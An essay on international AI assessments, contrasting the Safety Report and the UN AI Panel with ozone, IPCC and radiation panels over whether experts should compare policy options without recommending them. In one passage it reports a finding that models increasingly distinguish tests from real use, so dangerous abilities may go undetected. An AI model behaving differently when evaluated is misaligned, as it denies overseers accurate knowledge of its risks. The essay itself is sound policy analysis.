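# Scientific Findings and Policy Options in International AI Assessment: Lessons from the Ozone Panels

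## What international AI assessments do, and the choice they face

An international AI assessment is a review of AI research that a group of experts writes for many governments. Two groups now produce them regularly. One writes the *International AI Safety Report* (the Safety Report), which grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Both groups describe what AI systems can do and what harm they may cause, and leave policy choices to governments.

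A government that wants to reduce those harms also needs to know which measures would work and what each would cost. It is an open question whether an international panel should work that out. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, offers a precedent. Since 1990 its member states have had a panel of experts on technology and economics, alongside panels on the atmosphere and on damage to health and the environment. The technology panel evaluates ways of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals but is not allowed to recommend policy.

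### What an assessment is for

A scientific assessment is a structured review of existing research that experts write for clients who must make decisions. The authors run no experiments. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that helps to run the Safety Report, promised in 2023 that the report would summarise the best existing research and contain no new material. The authors add their judgement of which studies deserve weight and how far to trust a conclusion when the studies disagree. Academic review articles do much the same, but researchers write those for one another.

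Governments commission assessments partly because they cannot easily evaluate the evidence themselves. When the UN AI Panel released its first report in July 2026, it described governments making large decisions about AI based on conflicting evidence that changes fast and often does not fit local conditions. That *Preliminary Report* (2026) found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to examine the most capable AI models. A shared assessment gives every state the same document at the same time, which helps most where specialists are few. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel gives this as a reason for linking the panel to intergovernmental talks.

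*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments are liable to scrap and rewrite any AI rules they make before scientists agree on what the technology is and does. It traces the model of separate scientific assessment back to 1955, when the General Assembly set up the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR). The committee's experts estimate how much radiation people receive and how it affects them, and other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use the estimates to write safety standards. Velasco and colleagues credit this separation of science from rule-making with keeping the committee trustworthy through decades of geopolitical tension.

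AI adds a difficulty of its own, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in the second edition of the Safety Report. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for firm data may leave people exposed to serious harm. No assessment can resolve this dilemma, but a good one can show ministers how much is known and where the gaps are.

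In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a tension in all such assessments. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He argues that institutions that lose this balance lose their authority and decline. Assessments usually try to keep the balance by following a rule that they should be policy-relevant but not prescriptive, meaning that experts inform a decision without telling governments what to decide. Both AI assessments follow this rule.

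### The two AI assessments and the ozone treaty

The Safety Report began at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where countries agreed to support an international report on the science of the most advanced AI. The host government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it, according to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Bengio's team of more than 30 writers has full control of the text. Reviewers include senior researchers, AI companies, civil society groups, and experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and the writers decide which comments to adopt. The report is for policymakers, chiefly in the governments that asked for it, but it makes no specific policy recommendations.

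The UN AI Panel was set up more formally, by consensus of the General Assembly. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General proposed 40 members, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. They elected two co-chairs: Bengio, who now leads both assessments, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The panel covers the benefits of AI as well as its risks, but not military matters. Each year it presents a report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to every member state, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 to discuss the report's findings. UN officials do not review or approve those findings, as the panel noted in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*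 (2026), which announced its first short brief on a single topic.

The Montreal Protocol deals with a very different hazard, the loss of the ozone layer. For much of the twentieth century, manufacturers filled refrigerators, spray cans and foams with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that don't burn or poison people in ordinary use. CFCs are so stable that they drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer and cataracts, and damage to crops and sea life. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of CFCs and freeze production of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. They later turned these limits into phase-outs and added many more substances, and every UN member state has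 now joined. The member states, known as the Parties, must reassess their controls at least every four years, and they convene expert panels to supply the evidence. The *TEAP Primer*, the UN Environment Programme's guide to the technology panel for new delegates, describes the arrangement.

### Findings, options and recommendations

Suppose a homeowner hires a surveyor to inspect an old roof. The surveyor reports that the roof leaks in two places and that the timber under one leak is probably rotten. That is a finding, a statement about what is true or likely, with its level of confidence.

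The surveyor then sets out what the owner could do. Patching the leaks would cost £800 and last perhaps five years. A new roof would cost £12,000, require a month of scaffolding and last fifty years. Each of these is an option, meaning a possible action described with its likely effects, feasibility and cost, but without advice to take it. If the surveyor adds "replace it this summer", that is a recommendation, which is advice to take a particular action.

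An option, like a finding, makes factual claims that can be wrong. If the patch fails after two years, or the builder charges £15,000, the surveyor was wrong about something a second surveyor could have checked. A recommendation also depends on whether the owner means to sell next spring and what else the £12,000 would pay for. Two surveyors who agree on every figure can therefore give opposite advice without either being wrong about the roof.

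The same distinctions apply to AI. One finding, reported by Bengio and colleagues, is that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. One option in response would be for developers to give outside evaluators several weeks with each new model before release. Describing this option properly would require estimates of how many dangerous abilities the evaluators would catch, whether enough qualified evaluators exist, and what the delay would cost. "Governments should require outside testing" is a recommendation. Outside testing is a safeguard, meaning any technical, organisational or legal measure to reduce a risk from AI.

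### Two choices, not one

As in the roof example, there are two separate things to decide about policy: whether anyone assesses the options and their costs, and whether anyone recommends a policy. This gives four possible combinations, and there are international bodies that match each one, though one match doesn't quite fit.

UNSCEAR, the radiation committee, evaluates sources of radiation, exposures and effects. Velasco and colleagues point out that its mandate excludes economic impacts, the benefits of nuclear technology and policy options. This keeps its remit clear and its neutrality easy to defend, but the committee depends on others to work out what to do with its findings.

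A body can make recommendations without systematically assessing the options and their costs. The closest example in AI is the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group that met from 2023 to 2024. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue, both of which the General Assembly then created. The United Nations calls the advisory body a "policy-oriented expert group" and the new panel a scientific one. The advisory body is an imperfect example because it did discuss alternative institutional models, including an international AI agency, but it focused on how states should cooperate rather than on which safeguards work and at what cost.

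Other bodies both assess the science and recommend policy. The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee serves the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on toxic chemicals that linger in the environment. When a government proposes a chemical for control, the committee's experts write a risk profile. If they judge that the chemical warrants global action, they evaluate possible control measures, including substitutes and costs, and recommend whether the treaty's members should list it. The members make the final decision. The committee's advice is narrow because it covers one chemical at a time and the treaty already defines what listing can mean.

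The ozone treaty's technology panel reports on which substitutes exist for a controlled chemical, whether they are feasible and what they cost. Under its terms of reference, as UNEP sets them out, it may not recommend policy or judge the merit of national plans and regulations, but it can give technical recommendations when the Parties ask for them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has a similar role. According to Velasco and colleagues, its mandate includes assessing strategies for cutting emissions and adapting to a warmer climate, without prescribing any.

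| | Recommends no policy | Recommends a policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not assess options and costs** | UNSCEAR (radiation) | High-level Advisory Body on AI (loose fit) |
| **Assesses options and costs** | Technology panel of the Montreal Protocol | Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee |

In *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the General Assembly asked the UN AI Panel for an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". A report can meet that condition and still compare safeguards by effect and cost, as the ozone technology panel has compared substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals for decades. The ozone case matters because a ban on recommending remedies can be mistaken for a ban on discussing them.

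Both AI assessments therefore belong in the table's left-hand column, but it is less certain which row they belong in. Bengio and colleagues devote a chapter to managing risks, including technical safeguards. The UN AI Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that evidence of how well they work in practice "remains thin". Neither body has a standing duty to estimate what each measure would cost.

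The evidence dilemma is one reason to care about that gap. Bengio and colleagues fear two errors: waiting too long, and acting early and entrenching measures that fail. Better findings about risk help a government avoid the first error but do little to prevent the second, which is a mistake about the remedy. For example, a government can be right that AI agents are hard to control and still adopt a rule that doesn't work.

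States may have to choose remedies for AI risks soon. At the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework with independent oversight for managing those risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN AI Panel plans to bring its next annual report to the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, about six months into that period.

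## How the rule against prescribing policy works, and where it strains

The IPCC made the rule against prescribing policy famous, but it was also a place for policy debate in its early years. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded it in 1988, and Mahony writes in *Policy Relevance and Neutrality* that for its first two years one of its working groups was a forum for debating climate policies. Most participants came from rich countries, and several developing countries did not want such a body to become the main place where the world worked out its climate policy. In 1990 governments set up a separate negotiating committee, while the IPCC kept the job of assessing research. The committee drafted the UN climate convention, the treaty under which states still bargain over emissions.

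The two jobs mixed badly at the meeting that completed the IPCC's first report. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair, had written a synthesis of the three working groups' findings, but governments would not approve it. Hughes (2024) describes in *The Politics of Approval* how they settled for long extracts from the summary on physical science and a few of the milder conclusions about impacts and responses. According to one account she quotes, the meeting ended a day late, at four in the morning, with delegates crowded on the podium shouting at each other.

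Under the IPCC's governing principles, its reports "should be neutral with respect to policy", though they may need to "deal objectively" with factors that bear on particular policies. The same paragraph gives the IPCC the task of assessing options, so the drafters evidently saw no conflict between that task and neutrality.

Being neutral is harder than being non-prescriptive, because an expert who gives no advice can still tilt a decision by leaving out the cheapest option. The UN AI Panel's mandate requires only a non-prescriptive report, but much of the criticism of the IPCC is about neutrality.

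The IPCC has three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate, Working Group II the impacts of warming and how societies can adapt, and Working Group III the ways of cutting emissions, which the IPCC calls mitigation. Working Group III is the IPCC's closest equivalent to the ozone treaty's technology panel, with which the IPCC once wrote a joint report. The rule is hardest for Working Group III to keep because its whole subject is what people could do.

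### Approval line by line

Governments endorse the IPCC's work in two ways. They "accept" the full report, which under the procedures of the IPCC (2008) means they find it comprehensive, objective and balanced without having discussed every line. They "approve" the Summary for Policymakers, a document of about 30 pages, line by line. Before approval, the authors answer comments from outside experts and governments.

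An approval session usually lasts about five days. Staff project the draft on a screen, one passage at a time, and delegates propose changes until nobody objects. When they get stuck, the chairs send the interested delegations and the authors to a smaller "contact group". The authors judge whether a new wording still matches the underlying report, and Hughes thinks this is what separates the session from an ordinary treaty negotiation.

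Scientists can stop governments from adding claims to the summary that the research doesn't support, but they can't stop governments from removing claims that it does. Chris Field, who co-chaired Working Group II at the time, compared the process to valves in the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014). Scientists can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments can only move them out.

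Some governments are much better placed to do this than others. Hughes counted the interventions that a reporting service recorded when governments approved the three working group reports of 2021 and 2022. The European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of them. Most countries send a single delegate to the approval of the IPCC's synthesis reports, who cannot attend two contact groups at once.

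In return, governments get ownership of the findings, so a minister who dislikes one in an approved summary has to explain why his own delegation agreed to it.

### Writing about options without giving advice

Authors in Working Group III rely heavily on conditional statements of the form "to reach X, Y is needed." In *Mitigation of Climate Change*, Knopf (2014), an author of that year's report, passes on an example from Ottmar Edenhofer, the economist who co-chaired the group. To protect the climate, the world has to phase out, by the end of the century, almost all fossil-fuel power that does not capture its carbon dioxide. An oil exporter with no wish to limit warming could agree with that sentence, because it describes what a goal requires and leaves the choice of goal to the reader. The wording of the goal matters a lot, though, because a government would find it awkward to oppose a vague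 goal like "protect the climate" but can accept or refuse a specific one like "keep warming below 2 degrees."

An if-then statement can still steer people if it is the only one they see, so the 2014 report presents many. It draws on more than 1,200 scenarios, which are computer projections of how energy use, emissions and the economy might develop, with warming ranging from 1.5 to 4 degrees. It also estimates how much more it would cost to meet a target if the world gave up nuclear power, or if wind and solar stayed expensive. A government that rules out nuclear power can use these estimates to see the added cost.

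For scenarios close to the 2-degree limit, the modelled loss of global consumption in 2100 was 3% to 11%, with a median of 4.8%. This loss is relative to a world that makes no such effort, in which consumption grows at least fourfold over the century. The median is equivalent to losing about 0.06 percentage points of growth a year, so an economy that would have grown by 2% grows by 1.94% instead. Both descriptions are correct, but they leave rather different impressions.

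The IPCC's other main device is a fixed vocabulary for grading findings, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that AI researchers should adopt this practice, among others. The grades let readers apply their own standard of proof. For example, a minister who fears catastrophe can act on a "likely" finding, while one who fears wasting money can wait. Where experts disagree, IPCC procedures call for authors to describe the differing views, particularly if they matter to the policy debate.

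### The cuts of 2014

In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve the Working Group III summary, which condensed more than 2,000 pages into 33, and they made two large cuts to it.

One of the cuts was to the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, had co-led the chapter behind it, and his team had already spent months revising the text in response to governments' comments. Delegates reached it at about ten on the last Friday night, could not agree, and gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable wording. The group deleted almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples. Stavins (2014), in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, blamed no particular country. He saw an "irreconcilable conflict of interest", because many of the delegates also represented their governments in the climate treaty talks and so were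 reviewing research on agreements they negotiated.

The other cut removed figures that sorted countries by income. They showed emissions from upper-middle-income countries, such as China and Brazil, rising fast over the previous decade while those of rich countries levelled off at a high level. Governments were then preparing for the 2015 Paris climate conference, where they would decide who had to cut emissions. The existing treaty, the Kyoto Protocol, set targets only for developed countries, and a chart of fast growth elsewhere supported the case for changing that. David Victor, one of the authors, told Howard (2014), in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*, that Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia were among the objectors.

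Some of the objectors also had a methodological argument. Thirteen delegations, including India and Saudi Arabia, entered formal reservations about the same income groups in the full report, and the IPCC (2014) attached several of their statements to its record of the session. They pointed out that countries move between income groups over time, so comparing the groups' emissions can mislead. This is a fair point, since a country may be in the upper-middle group because its economy has grown quickly, and its emissions with it. But the usual remedy for a flawed grouping is to add a caveat or a second grouping, and the summary lost the analysis altogether.

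Neither cut changed the full report or its longer Technical Summary. Edenhofer and the other two co-chairs emphasized this in their reply to Stavins, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014). They added that the authors had agreed to the final wording, which they considered scientifically credible. Stavins accepted that the full report was intact, but his complaint was about the short document that most officials and journalists read.

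That July the journal *Science* printed three articles by report authors. Victor and two colleagues defended the income groups. They complained that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had spent years agreeing were robust (Pidcock 2014, *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*). Victor told Howard that he would ideally separate diplomats from scientists more firmly, though he couldn't imagine governments agreeing to it.

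Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha disagreed. They thought that insulating the authors would make the summary less relevant to policy, according to *Political implications of data presentation*, the Stockholm Environment Institute's abstract of their article. In their view, government approval is what distinguishes the IPCC's reports from many other technical reports. They wanted authors and officials to talk more, and earlier. Victor doubted that this would have helped, because almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had hinted at the later dispute. Hughes's evidence suggests otherwise, at least on country groupings. Governments had already argued over the groupings when they approved the report's outline, and they raised them again in their comments on the final draft.

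In the third article, Edenhofer and his colleague Jan Minx described scientists as mapmakers and policymakers as navigators. They wanted future reports to include several viewpoints and to examine how past policies had worked. In the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), Edenhofer said that the IPCC had tried to be open about its assumptions and that this approach "came under attack in Berlin". The dispute caused no lasting split, and two years later Stavins and Edenhofer were among the co-authors of a paper on the IPCC by Chan, Carraro and colleagues (2016).

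The delegates kept the cost tables and the comparison of technologies, but removed text that showed which countries were adding to the problem and text that assessed their own treaties. Emissions by income group are plainly a finding, so the IPCC would have faced that dispute even if it had kept to findings. Rich countries have raised similar objections. In 2022 the United States objected to a sentence comparing regions' shares of population and emissions, according to the Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows UN talks. North America, Europe, Australia, Japan and New Zealand had 15% of the people and 23% of the emissions.

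The two AI assessments do not face this danger, since no government can veto their wording. The drawback is that no government has agreed to any sentence in either one.

### Values that enter before any advice

All these devices assume that experts can settle the facts and leave the values to governments. Philosophers of science have long doubted this. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide how much is enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We demand much stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

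One answer is that scientists need not accept hypotheses. They can report the probability and let others decide, which is more or less what the IPCC's confidence levels are for. Rudner anticipated this answer and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has still accepted a claim about the probability, and had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough.

Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Her best-known case is a set of liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists disagreed about which slides showed tumours, and anyone who classifies a borderline slide has to lean towards either burdening industry needlessly or leaving people exposed. Douglas thought that values help to settle how much evidence is enough, but cannot replace evidence. In 2017, Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown applied this reasoning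 to the IPCC and argued that its authors make far too many such choices to hand them all over to governments.

The IPCC's history supports the philosophers' argument. In 2007 the IPCC left the most extreme projections of sea-level rise out of its physical science report because they were so uncertain. Mahony recounts that the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues protested that this was a disservice to policymakers. People who run coastal cities might well want to hear about a rise of several metres even if it is improbable. Leaving it out protects the report's authors from a charge of alarmism, but planners suffer the consequences if such a rise happens.

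Thresholds cause similar trouble. The climate convention commits states to avoid "dangerous" interference with the climate. In 2001, IPCC authors drew a diagram to help governments decide for themselves what counted as dangerous. It was nicknamed the burning embers, and its colours deepen as the risks from warming grow. A US government reviewer thought that even implying science could inform that judgement came too close to prescribing policy. Other reviewers thought the diagram put the onset of danger much too late. When a version came up for approval in 2014, the British delegation proposed deleting the dotted lines that marked the 1.5 and 2-degree targets, so that the figure would look neutral.

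Measures of cost reflect value judgments too. Global consumption adds up everyone's spending, so a dollar lost by a poor family counts the same as a dollar lost by a rich one. The figures from Berlin also left out the benefits of avoiding climate damage, as the summary noted. Bolivia formally complained that the IPCC put economic rationality above other human values and that its models favoured carbon markets over aid and shared technology.

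A panel therefore cannot be strictly neutral, even if it keeps to findings. Rudner's and Douglas's arguments are about findings, and the sea-level dispute concerned the physical science volume. Estimating costs adds more value judgements, but the lack of strict neutrality is not a reason to avoid estimating them. The practical problem is how to handle these judgements.

Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch (2015) agree with the critics that facts and values are entangled, but think the public will trust an assessment only if it takes no side, openly or by implication, where values are in dispute. They propose mapping several routes, each with its goal, means and side effects, and stating the values behind each. Readers can then revise their goals as well as their methods. A government might favour a 2-degree limit until it learns that the cheapest route turns farmland over to energy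 crops, and then prefer another route or another limit.

Roger Pielke Jr reached a similar position in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. An issue advocate tries to narrow a decision-maker's choices to a preferred one, while an honest broker tries to widen them, or at least make them clearer. Pielke's main worry was the "stealth" advocate, who presents a preferred policy as if the science dictated it. He thought brokering was usually a job for a group of experts with differing views, since one person rarely has the necessary range.

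Both replies are weak on who chooses which policy routes to include. Many of the 2014 scenarios met their targets by assuming large-scale burning of plants for energy and burial of the carbon dioxide, a technology that barely existed. Critics accused the modellers of telling governments that their targets were still achievable when little was being done to reach them. The technology has since appeared in national plans, and Mahony cites Beck and Oomen's argument that the IPCC became a "corridor-maker", guiding governments down a few agreed routes. Routes that abandon economic growth hardly featured.

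This seems to me a serious objection to the map of 2014 and a weaker one to mapmaking.

When an assessment covers too few policy options, the remedy is to add more, and outside reviewers can help. One government objected in 2014 that a scenario in which every country starts cutting emissions at once was "policy-prescriptive", because it treated rich and poor countries alike. It asked for the text to label this as an assumption and mention that the literature contains other views. Any careful author could make both changes. But no summary has room for every option, so the people who choose which to include keep some influence, however honest they are.

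### One safeguard written three ways

Suppose an assessment covers filters that block users' requests to an AI model for help with biological weapons. The same research could yield three quite different statements. The figures here are invented.

- Finding: "In published tests, these filters blocked about 90% of weapons-related requests and 2% of legitimate biology questions (medium confidence)."
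- Conditional option: "To block at least 80% of weapons-related requests, a government could require these filters, at a cost of about $5 million a year per developer and 2% of legitimate biology questions. Training models to refuse such requests would cost about $1 million and block 60%, which falls short of that goal."
- Recommendation: "Governments should require developers to install these filters."

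New evidence could overturn the finding or the option, but it could not settle whether to follow the recommendation. A government might accept every figure and still reject the recommendation, perhaps because it puts more weight on open research or thinks determined attackers will find another way.

Values enter all three statements. "Blocked 90%" sounds too comforting if a single successful request could lead to an epidemic, and "let through one in ten" gives the same result with a different emphasis. Somebody had to decide which questions count as legitimate. The option's list of drawbacks includes developers' money and researchers' lost answers but omits the privacy of users whose requests the filter reads. The authors can deal with much of this by giving both versions of the number, publishing their definition of a legitimate question and adding privacy to the list.

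A sentence such as "To keep the public safe, governments need to require these filters" prescribes policy even though it is phrased as a conditional. No government could reject the goal, and "need" rules out every alternative. To present the filters as an option, the authors would have to name a goal that a government could decline and describe at least one other way of reaching it.

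## How far current AI assessments go into options

Both AI assessments discuss safeguards at some length, but neither presents them as full options, comparing the likely effect and cost of each with the alternatives. In places, the UN AI Panel comes close to giving advice, moving from a finding to something like a recommendation without first setting out the options.

### The Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and they state that neither the report nor the government nominees who advise on it endorse any particular regulatory approach. They do discuss safeguards. In his foreword, Bengio describes the aim as a shared understanding of how AI is developing, what risks follow and what techniques exist to reduce them.

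The chapter on managing risk takes up about fifty pages, more than a third of the main text. Its five sections cover technical and institutional obstacles, the practices developers use to manage risk, technical safeguards and monitoring, models whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download, and ways for society to withstand harm. The chapter groups safeguards by type, and no section is devoted to what they cost.

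In 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This finding describes what the companies did, but a minister deciding whether to require the same safeguards of every developer would also need figures like those in the hypothetical filter example.

Bengio and colleagues also report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. These documents describe how a developer plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Most such efforts are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are turning parts of them into law. The count shows that the practice is spreading, but not whether it works.

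The comparisons may be missing mainly because there is too little evidence to make them, rather than because of the rule against recommendations. In another foreword, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, calls the world's risk management frameworks immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps".

The 2026 edition also has a narrower scope than the first. Bengio's team limited it to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems, and left out subjects such as bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They did this partly to complement the UN AI Panel, so a government that wants an international assessment of privacy safeguards now has to look to the Panel.

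### What the General Assembly asked the Panel to do

The UN General Assembly asked the Panel to assess existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. That list omits safeguards, but the resolution does not rule them out. The Panel may also issue short thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. The Assembly counted these as part of the annual report, so they must also avoid prescribing policy.

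The Panel's remit excludes military matters, so it does not cover chemical and biological weapons as a military concern, but it does discuss terrorists and other private groups who might make them.

Candidates had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so throughout their term. The Assembly did not require anyone to publish these disclosures, and it set no rule for when a member should step aside. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. Conflicts of interest would be an even more delicate subject for a panel that judged which safeguards those companies can afford.

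The Assembly had adopted these terms by consensus, but it appointed the 40 members by a vote, as Minkara (2026) recounts. They serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The Panel's budget is uncertain. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel within existing resources and encouraged states, companies and foundations to donate, with all donations made public. The Assembly may reconsider the terms when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, in the session that opens in September 2027.

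### What the preliminary report contains on safeguards

The members wrote their first report in about a month and a half, according to co-chair Maria Ressa, so some of its gaps are probably due to haste. The report is preliminary, and a comprehensive one is due in 2027.

Any member of the Panel could have refused to sign off, and the report would then have noted the disagreement, but nobody did. Ressa called the result the floor of the Panel's concern rather than the ceiling, because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. A panel that works this way would probably have the least to tell governments about the safeguards its members disagree on, which may be where governments most need help.

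The UN AI Panel counted 40-odd types of governance instrument, ranging from binding laws to technical standards, codes of ethics and voluntary promises by developers. Some have no way of measuring their effects, and others measure only inputs rather than results. The Panel warned that governance without effective measurement could become symbolic.

Elsewhere the Panel sounds much more confident. "Most instruments needed already exist", it wrote, and the open question is how to apply them. It is hard to see how the Panel could know this when it also found little evidence that the instruments work. Perhaps it meant only that the general kinds of tool exist, such as impact assessments and incident reports. In that case a government still has to find out which to use.

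The report does compare some options. One table covers four ways of releasing a model, from fully proprietary to fully open development. With a proprietary model, outsiders have no control and the developer has the most power to prevent misuse, though the Panel judged even that power insufficient. Once the developer publishes the weights, outsiders gain control and the developer's power to prevent misuse falls to almost nothing. A government writing rules on open models could use this table, but its entries are words such as "medium" and "almost none", and it has no row for cost.

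The Panel's best comparison comes from an experiment in Türkiye that randomly assigned nearly a thousand secondary students to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version that gave guided hints, or with no AI. Compared with students who had no AI, those using the ordinary chatbot performed 48% better during practice, and those using the tutoring version performed 127% better. On a later test, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse, which suggests that they had learned less than they seemed to. The tutoring version reduced this harm.

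This almost fully describes an option, because the researchers tested a tool with and without a safeguard and measured the benefit and the harm. A ministry would still want to know what the tutoring version costs to build and run, and whether the result would hold in other countries.

The Panel also questioned having a person check an AI system's work, a safeguard that governments often favour. It found that a human reviewer at the end of a task, or at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome. In the next sentence the Panel went beyond this finding about a remedy and wrote that people should concentrate on tasks with high uncertainty or ethical judgement, and on tasks that no machine can yet check.

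### Where the Panel comes close to advice

In its section on governance, the Panel wrote that "a balanced approach to AI governance would draw on a wide instrument spectrum", meaning binding law combined with softer tools such as industry alliances and government-endorsed guidelines. The sentence is conditional, but it has the same fault as the sentence about filters that began "to keep the public safe", because no government could reject the goal of balance. The Panel also offered no evidence that a wide mix of instruments works better than a few strong ones.

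The Panel also called for regular talks between leading AI developers, governments and scientists. It listed existing venues for these talks, including the AI summits, standards bodies and an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, and judged each of them "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It then named a UN-based platform, which would be open to every country and complement the existing venues, as "one promising option to host this dialogue".

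This passage is structured like an options assessment, with a purpose, the existing alternatives, their defects and a candidate. But it does not discuss the candidate's own drawbacks, such as cost or slowness, or estimate what it would take to improve an existing venue. The Panel is a UN body, so a government that distrusts the UN has an easy reason to ignore the passage.

The Panel came even closer to a recommendation on children. It rejected a ban on all use of generative AI by minors, arguing that a ban would block useful applications in education and health and would not protect adults. It then wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". Both judgements may be right, but the Panel did not estimate how many children a ban would protect or how much harm legal incentives would prevent, so readers cannot check either judgement.

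The Panel made its boldest claim about disinformation, writing that "the most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture". It meant that governments should regulate how companies design persuasive systems, not only the posts and messages those systems produce. Its evidence was that adjusting a model after its initial training can make it up to 51% more persuasive, and that the wording of its instructions can add a further 27%.

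These figures support the finding that design choices drive persuasion. They don't show that a regulator could control those choices, or that doing so would achieve more than moderating content. To call one shift the "most urgent", the Panel would have had to compare it with others. At the launch, Ressa described it as the report's strongest directional claim.

In each of these passages, the Panel expressed a preference among remedies before it had assessed them. The passages are few in a report that consists mostly of findings, and scientists often write that something is "needed" without thinking of it as policy advice. Removing the advice would make the report more neutral but no more useful, because governments would still have no comparison of the remedies to work from.

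### What governments asked for and what the co-chairs told them

Governments disagree about how far the Panel should go. On 19 June 2026, before the report came out, the co-chairs took questions from the General Assembly (UN, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript). Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations". China, in its own statement, hoped for practical recommendations. India endorsed the bloc's statement but warned the Panel to avoid "policy prescription". Switzerland took a similar position to India's.

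The European Union and the United Kingdom both asked how the Panel would tell governments that a finding clearly called for action without overstepping its mandate. Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations, because doing so would very quickly make it political and make it harder to stick to the evidence. Ressa agreed that policy was the delegates' job, but moments later she told them, "So we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". This was probably a slip, but it shows how easily the distinction gets lost in conversation.

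Some delegates' questions were in effect about policy options. South Korea asked for the Panel's view of the value and limits of existing governance efforts. Algeria asked where developing countries should focus their limited resources so as not to miss out on AI. Neither co-chair answered Algeria's question directly. A comparison of what various measures cost and achieve would have let them give a useful answer without telling Algeria what to do.

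At the launch on 1 July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke before the co-chairs and told governments "Do not wait", according to the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He then left the room out of respect for the Panel's independence. In the Panel's press release he urged leaders to act "without delay", and the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC) headlined its explainer, *AI explained* (2026), "Why the world needs to act now".

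The Panel itself is more guarded and describes the evidence dilemma without resolving it. Guterres resolved it in favour of acting, which he was entitled to do because he holds a political office and the Panel does not. But many people will have heard his message and never opened the report.

Journalists at the launch pressed the co-chairs on the same point, according to the UN's automatic transcript. A reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. The question was topical because the US government had just restored access to two models it had earlier withdrawn. Bengio answered that recommendations were not the Panel's role. Ressa added that the absence of recommendations made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila, and that the prescribing would happen the following week, when governments met in Geneva.

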